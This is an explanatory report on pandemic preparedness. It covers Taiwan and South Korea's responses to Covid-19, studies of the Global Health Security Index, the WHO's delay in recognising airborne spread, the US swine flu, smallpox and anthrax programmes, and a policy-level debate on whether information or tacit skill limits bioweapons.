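SARS caused 668 probable cases and 181 deaths in Taiwan in 2003, according to *Learning From Each Other in the Management of Natural Disaster and COVID-19*. Some of the laws and institutions that Taiwan used in 2020 predate that outbreak. Its Communicable Disease Control Act dates from 1999, when the government also merged several bodies into a single disease-control agency. The act divides the country into disease-control regions and provides for a central body to command other agencies, as Lin, Wu and Wu (2020) explain in *Reimagining the Administrative State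 in Times of Global Health Crisis*.

Officials gained experience with such powers during SARS, when they set up border quarantine and temperature checks. As a result of the epidemic, every airport had infrared thermometers by 2004 to detect passengers with a fever. *Policy Decisions and Use of Information Technology to Fight Coronavirus Disease, Taiwan* describes how quickly officials updated the quarantine and temperature checks in 2020.

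On 31 December 2019, the day China reported 27 cases of unexplained pneumonia to the WHO, Taiwanese officials began health checks on board flights from Wuhan. From 5 January, they tested recent travellers from the city who had a fever or respiratory infection for 26 viruses, including SARS and MERS, according to *Tourism under the Early Phase of COVID-19 in Four APEC Economies*. The government activated its central command on 20 January, a day before the first imported case. *How Taiwan, a non-WHO member, takes actions in response to COVID-19* describes how officials then traced that patient's contacts and monitored people in quarantine electronically.

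From 7 February, Taiwan refused entry to foreigners who had been in mainland China, Hong Kong or Macao in the previous 14 days, and required residents returning from the mainland to quarantine at home for 14 days. Travellers who arrived with symptoms were tested at the airport and kept in hospital until they had tested negative twice, at least a day apart, according to *A pre-symptomatic incubation model for precision strategies of screening, quarantine, and isolation*. By 6 June, Taiwan had recorded 440 cases, most of them imported, and seven deaths, as Hwang, Lin and colleagues (2020) report in *How Taiwan prevented the outbreak of COVID-19*.

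### Broader plans or luck?

Both places had prepared for a coronavirus, and the next pandemic was a coronavirus. An uncharitable reading is that they had planned as narrowly as Britain but happened to choose the right disease. South Korea even gained more practice with MERS in 2018, when it contained an imported case. *The Korean 3T Practice*, an analysis of the country's disease surveillance, describes the post-2015 system as resembling an extended version of the old one.

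Influenza would have been harder to contain by testing and tracing. People who catch it usually fall ill and infect others within a few days, so contact tracers have less time to reach the next person in the chain. These measures might have slowed a severe influenza pandemic without stopping it.

But most of what the two governments built was not specific to coronaviruses. South Korea can use its fast route to approve tests for any new pathogen, and paid leave helps people with any infectious disease to isolate. In the first days of January 2020, Taiwanese officials did not know which virus they were looking for, so they tested for 26. On 15 January they put the new disease in an existing legal category alongside Ebola, yellow fever and H7N9 bird flu.

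The equipment left over from SARS wasn't fully suited to Covid-19 either. Airport thermometers detect only people who already have a fever, and people with Covid-19 can pass it on before they feel ill. The 14-day quarantine made up for this because it applied to returning residents whether or not they had symptoms.

South Korea and Taiwan were therefore lucky in which disease struck, though probably less lucky than an unkind reading suggests. They had learned from experience that an outbreak could be stopped and had prepared to stop the next one, whereas British planners assumed that a pandemic virus could not be contained. The two countries' lists of diseases were not much longer than Britain's, which supports Matt Hancock's argument that considering too few remedies did more harm than preparing for the wrong virus.

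Geography also helped. *Estimating excess mortality due to the COVID-19 pandemic* compares deaths from all causes in 2020 and 2021 with the number normally expected. It estimates that there were about 120 extra deaths per 100,000 people worldwide, but fewer deaths than expected in Iceland, Australia, Singapore, New Zealand and Taiwan, which are all surrounded by sea. Australia and New Zealand had never had a large outbreak of SARS or MERS, so experience with those diseases cannot explain their success. South Korea is nearly an island too, since almost nobody crosses its only land border, which is with North Korea.

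Britain is also an island, apart from the land border in Ireland, but it did little at its borders in early 2020. Its busy airports would have made closure more expensive than in New Zealand. Still, the sea protects a country from a virus only if ministers are willing to restrict travel, which depends partly on what they have planned for. The success of islands is therefore only partial evidence against the importance of planning.

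### The countries that scored highest

Two successes are a small sample, but an index published in October 2019, by chance just before the COVID-19 pandemic, allows a larger comparison. The first Global Health Security Index ranked 195 countries by their readiness for epidemics. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), an American non-profit organisation, produced it with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security and the Economist Intelligence Unit. The United States came first and the United Kingdom second.

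The index gives each country a score from 0 to 100, based on six categories: preventing outbreaks, detecting and reporting them, responding quickly, the strength of the health system, compliance with international norms, and "risk environment", which includes the effectiveness of the government and the resilience of society. It measures general capacity rather than which diseases a government prepares for, so a country with excellent laboratories could score well while planning only for influenza. Studies of the index can show whether general capacity helped against Covid-19, but they can't directly test the effect of a narrow framing.

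Early studies made the index look useless or worse. *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* compared countries' scores on both measures with their reported deaths per million up to 1 July 2020. The Joint External Evaluation is a voluntary assessment that the WHO introduced after the West African Ebola epidemic. The two measures agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship. But the index's correlation with deaths was only 0.31, and the evaluation's was 0.37. Differences in the index therefore accounted for about a tenth of the variation in deaths (0.31 squared). The relationship was also in the wrong direction, since countries with higher scores tended to report more deaths.

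However, countries with good laboratories and reliable death certificates report more of their deaths, and they tend to be rich, with older populations that are more vulnerable to Covid-19. The virus may also have reached some high-scoring countries first. In *The Global Health Security Index*, Goldschmidt (2022) followed the major European Union countries and the United Kingdom over time. Early in the pandemic, the correlation between scores and reported death rates was 0.52. It had disappeared by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it was −0.55, so countries with higher scores tended to have lower reported death rates. The countries in this group are fairly similar in wealth and record-keeping, which makes the comparison fairer, but there are few of them.

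*Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor* (Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues, 2023) used excess deaths, which include undiagnosed Covid-19 deaths, and adjusted them for each population's age. According to the GHS Index website's summary, the vast majority of countries with strong capacities had lower death rates than less prepared ones. Several of the researchers worked for NTI, which helps produce the index, so they had an interest in the result.

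Ledesma, Papanicolas and colleagues (2024), a second team that included one of NTI's researchers, examined under-reporting in more detail in *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness*. They divided each country's reported Covid-19 deaths by an estimate of its true total. By the end of 2021, countries in the high-income region had reported about 75% of their deaths, and those in sub-Saharan Africa about 9%. A 10% higher preparedness score was associated with a 10.6% higher reporting rate, even after the researchers adjusted for income. Countries with higher scores still had more reported deaths, but that association disappeared when the researchers corrected for under-reporting. When they also adjusted for age, higher scores were associated with fewer deaths.

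| For each 10% increase in a country's score | First 100 days | First 300 days |
|---|---|---|
| Infections | 13.5% fewer (range 4.8% to 21.4%) | 9.1% fewer (1.1% to 16.5%) |
| Deaths, adjusted for age | 15.7% fewer (5.2% to 25.0%) | 10.3% fewer (0% to 19.5%) |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals, which allow for chance but not for errors in the estimates of true infections and deaths. Those estimates come from a model and are least reliable in the countries with the poorest records. The main analysis also used the index's 2021 edition, so some scores could reflect what countries had built during the pandemic. The researchers repeated the analysis with the 2019 scores to try to correct for this.

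Later work suggests a smaller benefit. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*, a 2026 study of 59 countries, links higher scores with lower excess mortality in 2020 and 2021 but shows no meaningful link from 2022 to 2024. When the researchers analysed advanced and emerging economies separately, the link was weaker, and in most years they could not distinguish it from chance. The index may therefore partly measure wealth. New Zealand's Public Health Communication Centre (PHCC) also reports that higher scores strongly predicted lower mortality in countries that are not islands, but had no meaningful relationship with mortality among islands.

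### What the Lancet study found about trust

The largest study, *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (The Lancet, 2022), reached a different conclusion. Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues compared 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021, looking separately at how many people caught the virus and what share of them died. They first adjusted for conditions that governments can't easily change, such as altitude, season, national income and the age of the population. Then they tested whether 28 other factors, including the two preparedness measures and their components, were related to the remaining differences between countries.

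Neither measure of preparedness was related to infections or to the share of infected people who died. Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic had low scores and did comparatively well on both outcomes. The strongest links were with trust. Countries had fewer infections where more people trusted the government, and fewer still where more people agreed that "most people can be trusted". If these links were causal, the world would have had 12.9% fewer infections if every country had matched Denmark's level of trust in government, and 40.3% fewer if every country had matched its level of trust in other people.

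This is uncertain, as Bollyky and colleagues acknowledge, because comparisons between whole countries can't establish causes. Trust between people was lower in countries with more corruption and inequality, and either of these could affect infections in other ways. The factors in their basic model also left about 60% of the variation in infection rates unexplained. There is other evidence that trust changes behaviour, though. *A practical agenda for incorporating trust into pandemic preparedness and response* cites studies in which more trusting populations followed stay-at-home rules more closely in 19 European countries, and washed their hands and wore masks more in 18 African countries.

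Under-reporting can't explain why the Lancet study found no benefit from preparedness, because it used corrected estimates from the same source as the 2024 study by Ledesma and colleagues, the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation in Seattle. But the Lancet team removed the effects of more background conditions than Ledesma and colleagues did, and looked mainly at a longer period, which included the first vaccines. Because they tested so many factors, they also counted a result only if the probability of getting it by chance was below 0.18%, instead of the usual 5%. A rough calculation from the confidence intervals suggests that none of the four results in the table above would have met that threshold.

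Both studies are compatible with a modest benefit in the first months, too small for the stricter test to detect. Such a benefit is plausible, because laboratories and trained staff matter most before a virus has spread everywhere. But the rankings did not predict how badly the United States and Britain would do. Bollyky and colleagues say that such measures do not account for poor leadership and dysfunctional politics. They also defend the rankings' designers, who meant to help countries find gaps in their defences and never claimed to predict the outcome of a particular pandemic.

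### Droplets and aerosols

When the WHO advised governments in early 2020, it knew that the new disease was a coronavirus and was not preparing for influenza. But it made a narrow assumption about how the virus spread between people.

People release wet particles of many sizes when they breathe, talk or cough. According to *How did we get here*, a history of these ideas, specialists in infection control had long called particles larger than 5 micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) "droplets" and smaller ones "aerosols", though some put the boundary at 10. They assumed that droplets land within one or two metres, while aerosols float. On that assumption, people could catch a disease spread by droplets only at close range or from surfaces where the droplets had landed.

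The 5-micrometre line is in the wrong place. For small spheres in still air, Stokes's law gives the falling speed:

speed = (density × gravity × diameter²) / (18 × viscosity of air)

Falling speed rises with the square of the diameter, so a particle ten times as wide falls about a hundred times as fast. A water droplet 100 micrometres across falls 1.5 metres, roughly the height of an adult's mouth, in five or six seconds. A 10-micrometre droplet takes about eight minutes, and a 5-micrometre one about half an hour. Many stay up longer because indoor air is seldom still and the particles shrink as they dry. A 10-micrometre particle was defined as a droplet, so it was supposed to land within two metres, but even a gentle draught could carry it across a large room.

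Jimenez, Marr and colleagues (2022) trace the error back more than a century in *What were the historical reasons for the resistance to recognizing airborne transmission*. For most of history, people blamed disease on bad air. After scientists discovered germs, the American health official Charles Chapin argued in 1910 that infection through the air was very unlikely, and his view became standard. Researchers demonstrated in 1962 that tuberculosis spreads through the air, but before 2020 specialists accepted airborne transmission only for the few diseases that clearly infected people in other rooms.

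On 28 March 2020 the WHO announced that Covid-19 was not airborne, except during certain medical procedures, and called claims to the contrary "misinformation". There were already reasons for doubt. On 10 March, 61 members of a choir in Skagit County, Washington state, had rehearsed for two and a half hours. One had symptoms, and 52 of the others probably or certainly caught the disease. Two people died. It is hard to see how one singer could have sprayed droplets directly onto so many people. But the singers had also sat close together, shared snacks and stacked chairs, so droplets and contaminated surfaces could explain at least some of the infections.

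In July 2020 the scientists Lidia Morawska and Donald Milton published an appeal, supported by 239 scientists, asking health authorities to recognise airborne spread and improve ventilation. The WHO conceded that such spread was possible, and in November it began to promote ventilation without explaining why. It described aerosols as important on 30 April 2021, 13 months after its first announcement, but still avoided the word "airborne". It did not say plainly on a web page that the virus spreads through the air at short and long range until December 2021. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the American public health agency, posted a similar acknowledgement in September 2020, removed it three days later, and accepted airborne spread in May 2021.

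### What each view required

The dispute mattered because the two views called for different precautions.

| | Droplets and touch | Inhaled particles as well |
|---|---|---|
| Where the danger lies | Within a metre or two of an infected person, and on surfaces | Anywhere in a badly ventilated room, and most of all close to an infected person |
| Masks | Needed where people can't keep their distance | Needed indoors even at a distance, with a good fit and filter |
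| Buildings | Clean surfaces and put up plastic screens | Ventilate and filter the air, and move activities outdoors |
| Hospitals | Surgical masks for staff near the patient | Respirators (tight-fitting masks that filter the air) and, where possible, special isolation rooms |

Keeping apart reduces exposure whether a virus spreads by droplets or through the air, because particles are most concentrated close to the person who breathes them out. But plastic screens do little against particles that drift around them, and Jimenez and colleagues say the screens may even be counterproductive. They argue that earlier acceptance of airborne spread would have brought earlier advice on masks, more emphasis on ventilation and separate rules for indoors and outdoors. It would also have saved some of the time and money people spent disinfecting surfaces.

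They were parties to the dispute, since Morawska was among them and many of the others had worked on airborne infection for years. It is also hard to say how many infections the delay caused. The WHO advises governments but cannot compel them, and some took precautions without waiting for its opinion. Many South Koreans already wore masks against air pollution or for fashion and put them on again in 2020, and they could benefit without knowing how far a particle travels.

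### How far the WHO's position can be defended

Early in 2020 there was little evidence on how COVID-19 spread. Investigators can rarely tell whether someone caught a virus by inhaling it or by touching a contaminated surface, and a two-hour rehearsal offers many opportunities for both. Experiments that could settle the question are hard to run, especially with a new and deadly virus. Many scientists thought airborne spread was likely, but in March they relied heavily on physics and comparisons with other diseases.

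The precautions were also expensive. If the WHO had declared the virus airborne, hospitals everywhere might have felt obliged to give respirators to all staff who treated Covid-19 patients, during a shortage. Poor countries would have struggled most to get them. Isolation rooms with their own ventilation also take time and money to build. Jimenez and colleagues accept that cost and shortages may have influenced health agencies.

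These reasons justify rationing respirators or admitting uncertainty, but not telling the public that the virus was definitely not airborne. The WHO could have said that airborne spread was possible, reserved respirators for the staff at greatest risk, and advised everyone else to open windows and meet outdoors. That advice would have done little harm if the droplet view had proved correct. By calling the claim of airborne spread misinformation, the WHO made it harder for officials to take simple precautions in case it was true.

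The WHO later tried to settle the terminology. From November 2021 it consulted 41 experts, including Morawska, Milton and several others who had argued for airborne spread. Its *Global technical consultation report on proposed terminology for pathogens* (2024), supported by the American, European, Chinese and African disease-control agencies, dropped the 5-micrometre line and every other size cut-off. It refers instead to "infectious respiratory particles", which come in a continuous range of sizes and spread "through the air" in two ways. In airborne transmission, someone inhales the particles, at any distance. In direct deposition, the particles fly a short way and land in someone's mouth, nose or eyes.

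CIDRAP, an infectious-disease news service at the University of Minnesota, described the report as a response to the confusion that inconsistent terms had caused during the pandemic. The new terms did not settle what hospitals should do. Under the new definitions, a nurse standing beside a patient may inhale particles as well as be hit by them. If that risk always called for full airborne precautions, staff would need respirators for many common infections. The WHO report rejects such a blanket rule and says the choice should depend on how severe and how treatable the disease is, how many people are immune, and what a country can afford. The experts could not agree on when full precautions are needed, and the WHO postponed changing its infection-control guidance until it had done more research.

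## What happened when governments prepared for biological threats that did not arrive?

Britain planned for a different pandemic from the one it faced. Governments can also act confidently on a scenario that never happens, and the United States has three well-documented possible examples: a mass vaccination against swine influenza in 1976, a smallpox campaign in 2003, and two decades of stockpiling against anthrax. The expected disaster did not occur in any of these cases, but that alone doesn't prove that preparing for it was a mistake.

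### Swine influenza, 1976

In January 1976, army recruits at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with respiratory infections. One refused to go to hospital, went on an overnight hike and died. Many of the others had the Victoria strain of influenza, which was already common, but on 12 February the CDC's laboratory reported a different virus, swine influenza, in four recruits, including the one who had died. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978), written at the request of the next health secretary, Joseph Califano, uses official files and interviews to reconstruct what followed.

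The CDC had good reasons to worry. Swine influenza had seldom passed between people since the 1920s, so hardly anyone under 50 would have antibodies against it. Its surface proteins differed from those of the strains then circulating, and leading experts assumed that a pandemic always followed such a change. They also believed that a similar virus had caused the pandemic of 1918, which killed about 500,000 Americans, many of them young adults. Edwin Kilbourne, a prominent influenza researcher, had just warned in the New York Times that pandemics came every 11 years, a claim he based on three dates, 1946, 1957 and 1968.

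There was much less evidence that the virus would spread. Blood tests suggested that up to 500 recruits had caught it, though only 13 had fallen ill apart from the man who died. Investigators found no other human outbreak in New Jersey, at other army camps or abroad. Reuel Stallones, one of the CDC's vaccine advisers, argued that a pandemic had followed every new strain found before. But before laboratories could identify influenza viruses, a strain that infected one barracks and then died out would probably have gone unnoticed, so the experts were generalising from strains that had spread widely.

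The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices, which advises the CDC on vaccines, met on 10 March. Most of its members put the chance of a pandemic somewhere between 2% and 20%, but they did not discuss these estimates at the meeting and told Neustadt and Fineberg about them only afterwards. Within five days, officials were treating a pandemic as certain.

| Date | Who | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
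| 10 March | Most of the advisory committee, in private | A 2% to 20% chance of a pandemic, with few expecting a repeat of 1918 |
| 13 March | David Sencer, director of the CDC, in a memo | A "strong possibility" of widespread swine influenza, from a relative of the 1918 virus |
| 15 March | David Mathews, health secretary, in a note to the budget director | The virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976" |

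Mathews had roughly doubled the death toll of 1918 because the population had doubled. He had also merged two separate questions, whether the virus would spread and how severe it would be. If the chance of a pandemic was 2%, and a pandemic had a 2% chance of being as deadly as that of 1918, the chance of a second 1918 was:

0.02 × 0.02 = 0.0004, or 1 in 2,500

This framing was narrow because officials planned for a virus that would return in the autumn and kill huge numbers of people, and gave little thought to what they would do if it did not return.

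Sencer's memo recommended vaccinating all 213 million Americans in three months, at a cost of $134 million. He argued that the government could bear needless spending better than needless deaths. Mathews later explained that no politician could tell voters after a pandemic that a risk of only "two or five percent" had not been worth the money. President Gerald Ford announced the programme before the end of March.

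Vaccination started late, on 1 October, after delays over children's doses and over who would be liable for injuries. On 16 December the government suspended it to investigate a link with Guillain-Barré syndrome, a condition that often causes paralysis and sometimes death. By then more than 40 million people, twice as many as in any earlier influenza season, had been vaccinated against a swine influenza pandemic that never came. The CDC has since estimated the extra risk at about one case per 100,000 people vaccinated, which implies roughly 400 extra cases.

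### Making a vaccine and using it

The manufacturers grew vaccine in eggs and had to order the eggs within about two weeks. The government therefore had to decide quickly whether to make the vaccine, but could decide later whether to inject people with it. At the March meeting, Russell Alexander, a public health professor, asked what evidence would make the government stop and stockpile the vaccine instead. Nobody answered, and Sencer, who chaired the meeting, did not pursue the point.

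Sencer's memo then combined manufacture, planning, vaccination and surveillance into a single "go or no go" choice. Neustadt and Fineberg criticise officials for committing to more than they had to decide, and for handling uncertainty in a way that left no room to reconsider.

The CDC's staff had a serious argument against waiting. The vaccine took two weeks to give protection, whereas influenza makes people ill within days and could cross the country by air. The programme's pace supports their argument. Clinics vaccinated about 40 million people in 76 days, and at that rate would have needed more than a year to reach 213 million. People would have come forward faster during a real pandemic, but vaccine stockpiled until the first outbreak would still have reached many of them too late. Vice President Nelson Rockefeller suggested asking military logistics officers whether they could carry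 out the vaccinations in two to four weeks, but no one followed this up.

Officials could have made the vaccine, prepared the clinics and decided in the autumn whether to open them, with another six months of evidence about whether the virus was spreading. Waiting would not have saved the $100 million budgeted for the vaccine itself, and its main benefit would have been medical. Alexander already thought, before anyone knew about the paralysis, that doctors should be slow to put foreign material into 200 million bodies unless they had to.

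### Smallpox, 2003

On 13 December 2002, President George W. Bush announced a new smallpox vaccination programme, more than two decades after the disease had stopped occurring naturally. The only known stocks of the virus were in two laboratories, one in the United States and one in Russia. After the September 2001 attacks and the anthrax letters that followed, officials feared that a hostile state or terrorists might have others. Bush said the government had no information that a release was imminent.

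The CDC asked the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, to follow the programme's progress. Its report *The Smallpox Vaccination Program* (2005) sets out three phases. Health departments would first vaccinate about 500,000 health workers in 30 days, then up to 10 million health workers, police officers and firefighters, and finally any members of the public who insisted.

The vaccination targets had a weak basis. In June 2002 the same advisory committee that had met in 1976 recommended vaccinating no more than 20,000 people, who would investigate cases or staff a few designated smallpox hospitals. It then recognised that patients would go to the nearest emergency department. In October it multiplied about 5,100 hospitals by 100 staff each to get roughly 500,000, which its chair called a "back-of-the-envelope" figure. According to the Institute of Medicine's *Lessons Learned from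 the Smallpox Vaccination Program*, a chapter of the same review, journalists had already reported that the White House was considering 500,000, and some people suspected political pressure. The government never explained its reasoning for the target of 10 million.

Health workers had to weigh the vaccine's known risks against an unknown risk of smallpox. The vaccine contained a live virus, related to smallpox, that could spread to patients and relatives and was dangerous to people with weak immune systems. Vaccination began on 24 January 2003 and soon reached 3,000 to 5,000 people a week. In late March, three recently vaccinated people died of heart attacks. Researchers later found no more heart attacks than they would have expected without the vaccine, but doctors had also begun to see inflammation of the heart, which the vaccine probably did cause. Vaccinations fell to a few hundred a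 week by the end of April. Five people received the vaccine in August 2004. By the end of that year, the total was under 40,000, less than 8% of the first phase's target.

The campaign also took staff from other work. In a March 2003 survey of local health agencies, 79% said the campaign had harmed their preparations for other kinds of bioterrorism. Some delayed childhood vaccinations or cancelled family planning clinics, and one county had to fight a tuberculosis outbreak at the same time. The CDC had estimated the cost at $10 to $15 per person, but two associations of health officials later calculated averages of $204 and $265.

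In May and June 2003, doctors in the Midwest encountered monkeypox, which is related to smallpox and resembles it. Their recent smallpox training seems to have helped them, but 13 days passed before anyone alerted the CDC. If the disease had been smallpox, vaccinated nurses could not have made up for that delay.

The committee did not judge whether the policy was right, because the CDC had asked only for advice on carrying it out. But it criticised the government for never explaining why the threat justified vaccination in advance, and for failing to revisit its assumptions as the programme slowed. CDC officials said at one point that 50,000 vaccinated people would be enough for an effective response, but they gave no evidence for this figure and did not explain why the plan had asked for ten times as many. A Senate committee reported in 2004 that the evidence that Iraq, one of the main suspects,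 had smallpox virus was weak.

One university health system answered Alexander's question. Its managers planned to vaccinate after an attack, and to do so earlier only if a smallpox case appeared anywhere in the world, the government gave them information about a serious risk, or someone found stocks of the virus outside the two official laboratories. Waiting is safer with smallpox than with influenza, because vaccination within a few days of exposure can still prevent the disease.

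### Anthrax and the national stockpile

Anthrax differs from the other two cases because an attack had already happened. Letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001 and showed that someone could obtain and use the bacterium, even if a much larger attack would be harder to carry out. Congress responded in 2004 with Project BioShield, which gives companies a guaranteed buyer for drugs and vaccines against biological weapons. The purchases go into the Strategic National Stockpile, a federal store of medical supplies that dates from 1999.

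The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal spending for Congress, reported in *Public Health Preparedness* (2022) that the health department committed about $4.8 billion to purchases for the stockpile in the financial years 2015 to 2021, not counting emergency money for Covid-19. A third of this came through Project BioShield. Nearly $3.5 billion, or about three-quarters of the total, was for anthrax and smallpox, neither of which was spreading. Protective equipment, which includes masks and protects staff from many diseases that do spread, received about $6 million, or 0.1%.

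The New York Times estimated that anthrax vaccine took up nearly half of the Strategic National Stockpile's annual budget over a decade, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *US to audit Strategic National Stockpile after New York Times investigation*. The Times journalists attributed the spending largely to the financial interests of companies, above all Emergent, the manufacturer. The GAO did not publish a separate figure for the vaccine.

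Officials gave the GAO more ordinary reasons. Anthrax and smallpox had been priorities for years, and products against them already existed, while those for many other threats were still in development. The anthrax vaccine expires after four years and a smallpox pill after seven, so the department has to keep buying replacements. It also can't easily pause, because the American government is the main customer and the factories might close. Between 2015 and 2021 the department spent $1.7 billion on four products from one manufacturer, partly to keep production going. In many years the cost of replacing old stock left little money for new products.

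This reasoning partly explains the neglect of masks. Hospitals buy masks every week but would not keep an anthrax vaccine factory in business, so a government might reasonably store what the market won't supply. But in a pandemic, every hospital needs far more masks at once. In 2020, demand for critical supplies quickly exceeded what the stockpile held. Congress then provided emergency funds, of which officials committed $6.1 billion to new stock, mostly ventilators and protective equipment.

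### The National Planning Scenarios

The stockpile was part of a wider shift towards preparing for terrorism. After 2001 the American government wrote 15 National Planning Scenarios, hypothetical major disasters that planners used to work out which capabilities the country needed. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, report that 12 of the 15 concerned terrorism, and argue that this skewed the resulting list of capabilities.

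The count is about right. *Situation Awareness through Feature Recognition* also classes 12 scenarios as deliberate attacks and three as natural disasters: an influenza pandemic, an earthquake and a hurricane. The U.S. Department of Homeland Security's *Target Capabilities List* (2007), which was based on the scenarios, acknowledges that terrorism dominates them and explains that the country had less experience of attacks than of natural disasters. This is a fair reason to focus exercises on attacks, because people most need to rehearse what they seldom do, but a poor reason to focus budgets on them, since a country may lack experience of attacks because they are rare.

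The list itself is less obviously skewed. Only about seven of its 37 capabilities mainly concern attacks or weapons, such as counter-terrorism investigation and bomb disposal. Others include laboratory testing, outbreak tracking, isolation and quarantine, and extra hospital capacity, all of which Britain lacked on the necessary scale in 2020. American planners had identified these needs 13 years before Covid-19, using scenarios mostly about terrorists. But the list came with no commitment of federal money, so a capability could be on it without anyone paying for it.

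The scenarios also understated the death toll of a pandemic. *Homeland Security Planning Scenarios and Summary Descriptions* (2016), a summary table from Brookings, lists 13,000 people killed or injured in an anthrax attack and 87,000 killed by pandemic influenza. Britain's planners allowed for 750,000 influenza deaths in a much smaller population, about 40 times as many per person. Covid-19 later killed more than a million Americans. But even the US government's own figures made a pandemic much deadlier than an anthrax attack, so they don't explain why it spent so little on masks.

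### When is unused insurance a waste?

Defenders of these programmes can compare them to fire insurance, which people don't regret buying just because their house never burned down. The Institute of Medicine committee made a related point, that people who prepare for an unlikely event can expect criticism if it never happens. The insurance comparison is a good answer to critics whose only complaint is that the vaccine went unused.

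Stockpiles can also be useful in ways their buyers did not expect. When mpox, then called monkeypox, spread through many countries in 2022, American clinics gave people at risk a vaccine that the government had bought mainly for smallpox. It worked because the two viruses are closely related. Some of the stockpiled anthrax drugs can also treat plague and tularemia, two other bacterial infections that worry weapons specialists.

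The mpox outbreak supports keeping smallpox vaccine in storage but does little to justify the 2003 vaccination campaign. That campaign used an older vaccine with more side effects, and the people vaccinated then were not a useful reserve for an outbreak two decades later. The stored vaccine was still useful because officials could choose whom to give it to.

Unlike fire insurance, which pays money the owner can spend on whatever the fire destroyed, a dose of anthrax vaccine protects only against anthrax, and it expires. According to HeraldNet's *Anthrax shots are going to waste, GAO reports*, more than 520,000 doses worth $12 million had expired in the stockpile by the time of an earlier audit. Auditors thought the losses could reach $100 million a year. The armed forces were buying the same vaccine and using it on soldiers, so the GAO proposed a shared inventory from which they could take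 the older doses first, which could have reduced waste without reducing protection.

As with the town's unused pumps, what separates a bad decision from a good one that wasn't needed is what officials knew when they made it. Some invented but plausible numbers show how this works for 1976. Suppose a moderate pandemic would have killed 60,000 Americans, and vaccinating everyone would have prevented half of those deaths. With a 2% chance of a pandemic, the programme would save on average:

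0.02 × 60,000 × 0.5 = 600 lives

At $134 million, the vaccine would have cost about $220,000 per expected life saved, in the dollars of the time, which a rich country could reasonably have paid. Ordering it in March was therefore defensible even at the lowest odds that most of the experts had in mind, whether or not the virus came back.

If half a year without further outbreaks had cut the chance of a pandemic to 0.2% by October, the average number of lives saved would have fallen to 60. Vaccinating all 213 million people would also have caused about 2,100 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome at the rate the CDC later estimated. Officials did not know that rate in October, but they knew that any new vaccine given to a whole population might have rare side effects, and that most of the money was already spent. Their mistake was to go ahead on the basis of the March decision without having settled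 what evidence would change their minds.

The smallpox campaign is harder to judge because some of the intelligence was secret, and a high enough chance of an attack would have justified almost any of the targets. But the government said it knew of no imminent attack. It already held vaccine and could have trained teams to give it quickly. Many hospitals that declined to vaccinate their staff were willing to train such teams. Officials needed a reason to think that vaccinating 500,000 people in advance, rather than 20,000, would save enough lives to justify the side effects and lost work, but they never published one.

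Buying anthrax vaccine after 2001 was a reasonable response to a real attack. The later purchases are more open to criticism, because each renewal was a chance to consider whether the money would do more good elsewhere. The health department was supposed to consider this in an annual review required by law. The GAO found that the department skipped the reviews for 2017, 2018 and 2019 after a reorganisation left nobody responsible for them. Officials relied on the 2016 review instead, and were still using it to guide the stockpile's regular purchases in 2022, the third year of the pandemic.

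## Is lack of information what stops people from making biological weapons?

Judging whether the American stockpiles were worth their cost requires some idea of how likely a biological attack is. That depends partly on what stops the people who would like to carry one out, which experts disagree about. Some think the main obstacle is not knowing how, which would mean that every published method, every advance in biological engineering and now every better AI model adds to the number of possible attackers. Others think instructions are easier to get than practical skill, a working organisation and suitable materials, and that attackers fail because they lack these things, which no document can supply.

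Either account can frame the risk too narrowly. A government that thinks only about information may restrict publications and neglect the people who already have the skills. A government that relies on the difficulty of laboratory work may not notice when new tools make that work easier.

### The case that information is the obstacle

Synthetic biology, a field that took shape in the early 2000s, aims to make living things easier to engineer. Its founders said this would let many more people use the technology, including some dangerous ones. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* (Jefferson, Lentzos and Marris, 2014) traces how security specialists took up the idea. In 2009 the political scientists Gautam Mukunda and Kenneth Oye described the field as an "assault on the necessity of tacit knowledge", the practical know-how that is hard to write down. Two former American senators warned in 2011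 that a small team with graduate training could soon make weapons that once only a state could have made.

If information is the obstacle, the danger can only grow, because nobody can withdraw a method once it is public. AI models could speed this up by answering questions from people who would not have understood the original paper. In February 2025, senior leaders at the Munich Security Conference worked through a fictional pandemic that extremists had engineered with the help of AI, which caused more than 850 million cases and 60 million deaths. *Safeguarding Against Global Catastrophe*, O'Prey and Teran's report on the exercise, concludes that such an attack is plausible in the near term and that AI is lowering the barriers to biological weapons. But the scenario assumed that the extremists would succeed, so the exercise could show what might follow an attack but not how hard it would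 be to carry out.

Past warnings have a poor record. In 2008 an American commission judged that terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction by the end of 2013, and that they could obtain a biological weapon more easily than a nuclear one. No mass-casualty biological attack followed. One failed forecast at slightly better than even odds proves little, but the absence of such attacks has troubled some people who believe biological weapons are easy to make. In *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*, Adalja (2015) recalls presenting that standard view in countless lectures. Almost every time, someone asked why no large attack had happened, and he never found his answer satisfactory.

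### The case that skill and organisation are the obstacle

The philosopher Michael Polanyi described tacit knowledge by saying that "we can know more than we can tell". Some of it could be written down, but nobody has bothered to do so. Some is physical, like a cook's feel for dough, and comes only with practice. The rest belongs to teams whose members have learned to combine different kinds of expertise. A lone attacker with a perfect set of instructions would still lack much of this knowledge.

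Even well-funded governments lose practical know-how. When the United States tried in the early 2000s to remake a foam used in its Trident missile warheads, many of the specialists had retired, and the work ran into delays and extra costs. In biology, one controversial virus experiment took ten years to prepare and four to carry out, but was reported in an eight-page article. Kathleen Vogel, who studies how analysts assess weapons threats, interviewed the scientists behind another well-known experiment and found that one step depended on a craft skill. The published instructions did not indicate how difficult that skill was.

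Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley made the same case on a larger scale in *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012), using evidence from past weapons programmes. She interviewed people who had worked in the American and Soviet programmes and compared those programmes with three smaller ones. She expanded the paper into a book two years later.

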